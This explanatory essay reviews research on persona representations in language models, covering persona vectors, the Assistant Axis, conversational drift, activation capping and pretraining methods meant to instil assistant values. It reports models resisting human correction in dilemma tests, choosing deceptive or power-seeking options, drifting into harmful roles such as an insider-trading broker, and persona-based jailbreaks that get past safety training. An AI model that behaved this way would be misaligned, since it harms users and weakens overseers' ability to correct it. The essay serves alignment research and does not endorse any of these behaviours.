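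A trait such as recklessness doesn't usually have a number of its own, so researchers look for directions in the space and measure how far a point lies along each one, as Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?*. Suppose a model has only two activations, and its reckless answers average (5, 2) while its careful answers average (1, 5). Subtracting the careful average from the reckless one gives (4, −3), which has a length of 5. Dividing by that length gives the direction from careful to reckless, (0.8, −0.6). A new answer at (3, 1) scores 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.8 along this direction. The reckless average scores 2.8 and the careful one −2.2, so the new answer is much nearer the reckless end.

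This subtraction is central to *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), by Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, describes the method. Researchers prompt a model to show a trait, such as malice, and then to suppress it. Another model discards answers that are incoherent or don't follow the prompt. The persona vector is the average activation for the answers meant to show the trait minus the average for those meant to suppress it. Researchers can then add a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model writes. This is called steering. If the new text is more malicious, the direction affects the model's behaviour and isn't just correlated with it.

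### From 275 roles to one axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extended the method from single traits to whole characters. They studied three post-trained models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used another language model to help list 275 roles, including gamer, lawyer, oracle and leviathan. They wrote five prompts for each role and combined each prompt with the same 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 answers per role. They also had each model answer the same questions without assigning it a role.

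A judge model separated the answers in which the tested model fully took on the role from those in which it played along but still called itself an AI. For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the middle-layer activations over all the answer tokens, separately for full and partial role-play. They then ran principal components analysis on these averages, which numbered 377 to 463 per model.

A few components captured most of the differences between roles. The first 4 components explained 70% of the variance in Gemma, compared with the first 8 in Qwen and the first 19 in Llama. However, these figures come from averaging many answers to the same questions, which removes most of the variation between individual answers. In ordinary chat responses, the persona components accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations.

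The roles' positions on the first component were similar across all three models, with correlations above 0.92. In Llama, the roles at one end included ghost, hermit, wraith and bard, and the other end included interpreter, tutor, reviewer and consultant. The analysis did not include the model's ordinary answers, but they fell near the consultant end, 3% of the way in from the most extreme role. On the next nine components, these answers were much nearer the middle.

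Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis directly:

axis = average for the default assistant − average for the fully played roles

It pointed in a similar direction to the first component. Their cosine similarity at the middle layer was above 0.71, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

The first component may partly reflect how the data were constructed. Many roles contributed two averages, one from answers that included an admission of being an AI and one from answers that didn't, so a component separating the two kinds of answer would explain a lot of variance whatever the roles were. The choice of roles matters too. If the list had been 275 ordinary professions, with no ghosts or leviathans, the largest difference might have been between manual and office work.

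Steering a model along the axis changed how readily it took on a role. When prompted to be a debugger, Qwen still gave its name as Qwen. After the researchers steered it away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose. So the axis is related to wording, since its far end has a recognisable style.

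### What pretrained models show

Lu and colleagues also looked for the axis in pretrained models. They had the pretrained version of Gemma read the answers written by the post-trained version and recorded its activations. The first three components closely matched those of the post-trained model, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. This shows that a pretrained model distinguishes the roles when it reads them, but the match is unsurprising because the two models are closely related and the text was identical.

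Their steering experiment is better evidence, because the pretrained models wrote the text. The researchers used the axis from post-trained models to steer the pretrained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B as they completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant end produced more therapists and consultants, and fewer speakers with a spiritual or religious purpose. The speakers also described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful more often. The assistant persona therefore seems to draw on helpful human characters that were already in the pretrained model, as the persona selection model predicts.

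Some traits have usable directions very early in pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from published intermediate versions of OLMo-3-7B. The first vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining and could steer the finished assistant, even though their cosine similarity with the final vectors was only about 0.3. Malice developed early, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. These are broad traits, though, and a direction for malice could form long before a model can tell one malicious character from another.

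### When conversations pull a model away

Lu and colleagues studied persona drift, in which a model gradually leaves its usual persona, by having other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when they helped with coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Requests to write in a particular authorial voice also moved them away.

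A model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, not on a slow accumulation of drift. That message's content explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's next position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. A practical question could therefore bring a model back. After Qwen had accepted the role of an information broker who arranged insider trading, a series of requests for explanations returned it to the assistant's usual range.

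A model far from the assistant end is more likely to give harmful answers. When the researchers gave a model a role and then asked it a harmful question, its initial position correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52. That leaves most of the variation unexplained, and the role itself mattered a great deal. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

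Emotional conversations may cause drift by triggering storytelling. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues studied Gemma-3-4B, a small model, and found an internal feature that was active during most of its role-play and all of its stories. The feature was active in 4.3% of ordinary assistant answers, but in 23% of answers to a user expressing stress. In some answers where it was active, the assistant became theatrical and even added stage directions.

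Coding may not keep models in persona as reliably as Lu and colleagues found. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied a real coding session with 1,242 user turns at 12 points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. They compared the answers with those that followed meaningless filler of the same length. On a scale from 0 to 3 for sounding like an assistant, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session. For example, a model might choose Python instead of saying it had no preferences.

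The two studies can both be right. Lu and colleagues measured activations while the model was helping with code, whereas Ding and colleagues scored its later answers to questions about itself. A preference for Python is also a much smaller departure from the assistant than a claim to be a ghost. The drift did not depend on that session's history, because text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect.

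### Capping the activations

Lu and colleagues tried to prevent drift by setting a minimum position on the axis, a method they call activation capping. If h is the list of activations, v the axis scaled to length 1, and τ the minimum, then:

new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h·v is the position along the axis. If the position is 2 and the minimum is 5, the formula adds 3 units in the assistant's direction. If the position is 6, the formula adds nothing.

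They applied capping to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on jailbreaks, which here are prompts that use a persona to get around a model's safety training. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so roughly a quarter to a third would still work. Performance didn't fall on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But the researchers chose the settings by their results on these same tests, so the figures probably make capping look slightly better than it is.

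None of the four tests measured how well a capped model writes fiction or role-plays, where capping seems most likely to do harm. A novelist who asks for a convincing villain wants the model to move away from the assistant persona. Capped Qwen still accepted the information broker's role, but it refused the user's unethical requests or redirected them to legal alternatives.

Capping also works only while someone applies it, and Li and colleagues point out that anyone running an open-weight model can remove such controls. They propose instead training the model's weights away from an unwanted persona's direction.

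Beckmann and Butlin used capping to find out whose persona the axis tracks. They replayed a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B comes to present itself as conscious, and capped its activations only while it was writing. Its answers stayed near the assistant end, but its activations while reading the user's messages were almost the same as without capping. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the model uses the axis to represent the user during the user's turns. If so, a position on the axis describes whoever is speaking. This evidence is preliminary and comes from one conversation. They also warn that the case for a persona space with few dimensions rests on a single study of fairly small open models.

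### Same words, different speakers

The Assistant Axis alone doesn't show that roles differ in anything beyond wording. A bard's answers contain a bard's words, and the averages include the activations for those words. To separate persona from wording, researchers need to keep the text the same and change only the speaker.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, ran the same answer through Qwen2.5-14B twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as cautious. Counting words couldn't distinguish the two runs, but the activations differed, and in similar ways across four unrelated subjects. Nadaf repeated the procedure with contrasts of style, such as formal and casual. About 82% of the set of directions for persona lay outside the set for style. The overlap was still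 far more than chance would produce, so persona and style are related but distinct.

This resembles Bakhtin's example of two people saying "Life is good". The directions also affected behaviour, which suggests that the activations do more than record the word "reckless" in the prompt. When Nadaf removed the directions throughout a narrow training run that normally causes emergent misalignment, broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. However, removing them also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so they aren't specific to a general persona. The study covers only one model and one contrast of character.

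In model-written text, function words may reveal little about such differences. In *LLMpedia* (2026), models wrote encyclopedia articles on the same subjects under different political personas. The personas changed which people the articles featured, but the function-word profiles had cosine similarities of 0.96 to 0.98. *LLMpedia* interprets this as a stable fingerprint of the model. I put less weight on these scores because two unrelated writers might also score highly if the word frequencies weren't rescaled.

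### One writer for every role

In Lu and colleagues' study, each model wrote the answers for all 275 roles. Before running PCA, the researchers subtracted the average of all the roles, which removed whatever the roles have in common, including any style the model gives to every character. So the analysis can't show how large the differences between roles are compared with what they share.

Danilov and colleagues come closer to separating the two. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, to compare Gemma's default assistant with four role-play personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy) and with characters in stories it wrote. The personas kept many of the assistant's features, but the story characters mostly lacked them. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5%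 of samples from the assistant and from each persona, but in no more than 2.2% of stories.

The shared features look like an author showing through the characters, but they may come from the situation instead. The assistant and the personas were all replying to an emotional user, while the stories had no user to comfort. The stories also had different characters. Having Poppy both chat with a user and appear in a story would show whether the features come from the assistant or the situation.

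The roles in the Assistant Axis study are also types, like the lovers and schemers of the Renaissance stage, and the prompt names the role for the model. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, used named fictional characters instead. They calculated which traits tend to go together from millions of volunteers' ratings of 2,000 characters. They then extracted directions for 385 traits from Qwen2.5-7B by having it play characters with extreme ratings, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for "cunning".

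The similarities between the model's directions closely matched those between the human ratings, with a correlation of 0.77. Some of this match could come from using the same characters for related traits. On a smaller set of traits, the correlation was 0.64 without character names and 0.78 with them, so the names explain only part of the match. The result shows that the model organises traits much as people do, but not that it has a separate representation of Baelish's voice or relates him to other characters by the same author.

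In the social-network experiment, five models took turns playing the same 43 personas, so the posts can be used to compare author and character. One model could read all the posts with the personas' names removed, and researchers could average its activations for each pairing of writing model and persona. The reading model would be representing something like authorial style if the averages grouped by writer even among posts on the same subject, and the character if they grouped by persona across all five writers.

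## Synthetic Persona Pretraining: teaching the assistant's persona from the start

Pretraining text has so many speakers that nobody can trace an assistant's values to any one of them. Minder and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a speaker. They added its comments to about a tenth of the pretraining documents, then tested whether the finished assistant took on the speaker's values. Under the persona selection model, post-training picks the assistant from personas learned in pretraining, so supplying a good one early should help.

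### A speaker added to 51 million documents

The invented speaker's values come from a constitution written for the study, with 35 articles on subjects such as privacy, honesty and the concentration of power. A language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, read each selected document up to a random point and wrote a short first-person comment, or "reflection", on it. If the document contained a slur, the reflection was supposed to explain the problem and cite article 2.3, on hate speech. For a recipe, the reflection needed only one sentence saying that nothing was at stake.

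The reflections average 53 tokens, and even in the largest training run they made up only 0.55% of the text. Half of the annotated text came from documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful, and the other half from a random sample of the rest. The classifier also raised many false alarms, so much of the text the persona commented on was ordinary. When Claude Opus 4.6 rechecked 975 documents from the most severe category, it confirmed only 2.7% and rated 61% as benign.

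A special assistant token comes before each reflection. The researchers did not train the model to predict this token, so it learned what follows the token but not when to produce it. They also prevented the model from using the reflection when predicting the rest of the document.

The experiments used models of two sizes, one with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens and one with 3 billion trained on 500 billion tokens. Each size had five versions. One was trained on reflections from the start of pretraining, one only at the end, and one at both times. The other two were trained without reflections, and one of those also learned nothing from the documents flagged as harmful.

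All five versions then received the same post-training on 300,000 short conversations. Qwen had written the assistant's replies to follow the constitution and cite its articles, and each reply began with the assistant token. Even the versions trained without reflections therefore learned something about the constitution.

### Constitution questions and moral dilemmas

To test how well the models followed the constitution, the researchers used 678 questions, each with four plausible courses of action. AI agents wrote all but eight of the questions. In one, the organiser of a composting scheme wants more households to join. The right answer is to publish figures on the waste it saves and let people decide, while one wrong answer is to shame households that haven't joined. Guessing would score 25%. The larger model scored 66.7% if it was trained on reflections from the start and 55.2% if it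 was trained on none. The smaller model scored 37% and 26%.

The researchers also used AIRiskDilemmas, an existing collection of two-option dilemmas that the reflections didn't target. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients can keep getting the drug. The measure is how often a model chooses a risky option, such as deceiving people or seeking power. This table shows the improvement, in percentage points, from seeing reflections from the start:

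| Test | Compared with | 1.7 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution, all questions | No reflections | 11 | 11.5 |
| Constitution, hard questions | No reflections | about 6 | about 18 |
| Constitution, hard questions | Late reflections | about 7 | about 14 |
| Dilemmas | No reflections | 2.2 | 18.2 |
| Dilemmas | Late reflections | about 4 | about 19 |

General capabilities were broadly similar across the versions, apart from a small drop in the larger models that had late reflections. Late exposure was enough to make the models more resistant to harmful requests.

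The growth on the dilemmas from about 4 points to 19 is the study's most striking result, but it rests on one training run per version. The version with both early and late reflections was trained further from the version with only early ones, and the version with only late reflections was trained further from the one with none. The two versions with early reflections had similar results, but they share most of their training, so neither independently replicates the other. The reported confidence intervals cover variation between questions but not between training runs. The larger model was also trained on more text and about five times as many reflections, so the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

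Besides its timing, the late version may have done poorly because it never learned a document and its reflection together. It had already learned the annotated documents when they returned at the end of pretraining, and it then trained only on their reflections. A separate test on the smaller model also didn't teach the two together, since reflections appeared from the start but the model didn't train on the text of the harmful documents. On the constitution questions, that model scored close to the version with no reflections.

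The dilemmas about resisting human correction were also an exception, as the larger model with no reflections made the fewest risky choices on them. This is a concern because developers need an assistant to accept correction if its other values turn out wrong.

### Preferences the models rarely act on

When the small post-trained models had to answer with a letter, they picked the first option about 95% of the time. Minder and colleagues therefore used log-probabilities to measure the models' preferences. They asked each constitution question four times, rotating the options so that each appeared once as A, B, C and D, then summed the log-probabilities the model gave to each option's letter.

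Suppose each log-probability is the sum of the option's own appeal, m, and a bonus for the letter, b. Apart from a constant that is the same for all four options, the total for option o is:

score(o) = 4 × m(o) + b(A) + b(B) + b(C) + b(D)

Every option gets the same four bonuses, so the option with the highest score has the greatest appeal. The bonuses cancel exactly only if the bonus for a letter doesn't depend on the option beside it.

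This is a reasonable way to compare small models, but it detects a leaning that would mostly not show in their ordinary answers, so a score of 66.7% doesn't mean the assistant would act on the constitution two thirds of the time. The dilemmas have a similar limitation, because the researchers again compared the probabilities of two fixed options. Neither test shows what the assistant would do during a long task where nobody has written out the choices for it.

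### Persona binding

The early version's advantage was hardly visible before post-training. At the end of pretraining, the larger model scored 52.1% on the constitution questions with early reflections and 49.3% without any, a difference that chance could explain. On the dilemmas, the gap was 2.8 points. Post-training, which was the same for every version, widened the gaps to 11.5 points on the constitution questions and 18.2 points on the dilemmas.

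Minder and colleagues explain this by what they call persona binding, meaning that post-training has to attach the assistant to the persona that pretraining installed. If it attaches the assistant to a different persona, the installed values don't carry over. However, they tested the pretrained models on plain-text questions, apparently without the assistant token, so nothing in the prompt cued the persona. Putting the token before the answer would have shown whether the pretrained models already had the values.

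To test binding, the researchers kept the users' messages in post-training but replaced Qwen's replies with the original ones from the source datasets. The matched replies improved the scores of all the larger versions, so the researchers measured how much more these replies helped the early version than the one with no reflections. The extra gain was large on the dilemmas and much smaller on the other tests. With mismatched replies, the early version had no large advantage on the dilemmas.

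Another test removed every post-training reply that cited a particular article of the constitution. When prompted on that article's subject, the early version still cited it at 21% of its usual rate, averaged over five articles. The version with no reflections never cited it, since it had no way to know the article existed. The assistant's replies therefore drew on something the persona had said only in pretraining.

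It is less clear what the model used to make the connection. Qwen wrote both the reflections and the matched replies under the same constitution, so the model could have relied on the values, the bracketed citations or Qwen's own habits of phrasing. Testing replies by a different model following that constitution, and replies by Qwen without it, would help separate the effect of the values from that of Qwen's authorship.

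The early version's values were fairly durable. They barely changed when the researchers replaced the usual chat format with plain labels for the user and the assistant. Further training on 60,000 examples from chemistry education weakened the values of every version, but the early ones kept their lead. The experiments didn't include the long reinforcement learning that large developers now use. Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training can't install values that were not learned in pretraining, but one short round of post-training isn't enough to establish that.

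### Changing how pretraining text describes AI

Developers could also change what a model reads about AI systems, without writing any lines for the assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. They generated millions of research papers, news articles, science fiction passages and other documents about AIs facing high-stakes choices. The AI behaves well in one set of documents and badly in the other. Each set made up about 1% of one model's training text.

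Another model trained on text from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, including characters such as HAL 9000. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between a well-behaved and a misaligned action. They had generated about 2,800 documents of each kind for every question in the main set, but none for a second set based on textbooks. These are the shares of misaligned choices before post-training:

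| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The second column of results is better evidence than the first, where thousands of documents about nearly the same situation come close to giving away the answer. In the second column, the good examples still reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, while the bad examples had no effect. Removing discussion of AI also helped, but the blocklist removed neutral writing as well as portrayals of villains, so this doesn't show that those portrayals caused the misaligned choices.

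After post-training, and when prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the main questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained with bad examples also ended up better aligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away. The models trained with good examples scored two to four percentage points lower on average on tests of general ability.

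These results fit the recommendation by Marks and colleagues to add stories about admirable AI. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining led to 15.2% misaligned choices after post-training, almost as few as the 13.2% from adding them throughout. That is harder to reconcile with Minder and colleagues' finding that adding reflections late did not improve results on the dilemmas.

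The difference may arise because the two tests require different amounts of generalisation. Documents about an AI accepting shutdown come close to giving the answer when a model is asked whether an AI should accept shutdown, and a model can learn that answer late in training. A reflection on a news story about fraud doesn't directly cover what an AI should do with fabricated trial results, so the model has to generalise from the persona's comments to its own choices, which may take longer to learn. But the two studies also differ in model size, amount of added text and method, so this is only one possible explanation.

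### The assistant token as a speech tag

The assistant token marks who is speaking, like a speech tag in a novel or the name before a speech in a play. Because the token identifies whose words come next, the model only has to learn how that speaker responds to the text so far.

Learning this persona is much easier than learning a character from fiction. The token always comes before the persona's words and, during pretraining, always marks the same speaker, while speech tags in novels are often late, vague or missing. The persona also comments on up to 51 million documents, and few fictional characters have more than a few thousand lines. Finally, a novelist writes the whole cast, but Qwen wrote only this one speaker in the reflections.

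The study therefore shows that a model can learn a labelled, consistent speaker, and that post-training can make this speaker's values part of the assistant. It doesn't show that the model would have recognised the speaker by style in unlabelled text.

In a preliminary test on the smaller model, Minder and colleagues found that post-training with a different assistant token removed the reflections' benefit against harmful requests. In the full study, however, matching the token had only a small effect, while matching the replies had a much larger effect on the dilemmas. The model may therefore have been able to recognise the persona without its label. But the matched replies shared much more than style with the reflections, and the bracketed article numbers alone could have identified the speaker.

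The study's closest test of wording compared first-person and third-person reflections on the smaller model. Qwen's instructions required both kinds to make the same points and cite the same articles. On the constitution questions, the model trained with third-person reflections scored close to the one trained with no reflections. Saying "I" seems to have helped the model treat the values as the speaker's own. But the post-training replies also contained first-person reflections, so the third-person ones may simply have matched those replies less closely.

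Nobody measured whether the finished assistant sounded like the reflections. Any likeness could have come from post-training, because Qwen wrote the post-training replies as well as the reflections. The researchers planned a more direct test of whether the assistant had taken on the speaker's identity as well as its values, but they dropped it. About 10% of the reflections included one of five facts about the persona, such as its name, Cato, and only three of those facts appeared in post-training. The test would have involved asking the assistant for the other two.

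A test of whether a model can connect a voice to a set of values would need at least two invented commentators and no token. They would comment on the same kinds of documents, but each would have its own values and its own habits with words like "but" and "the". Post-training would then use replies in one commentator's style, on subjects that reveal nothing about values, such as arithmetic and cooking. If the assistant then made the same choices in moral dilemmas as that commentator would, and switching the style switched the choices, the model must have linked the values to the voice.
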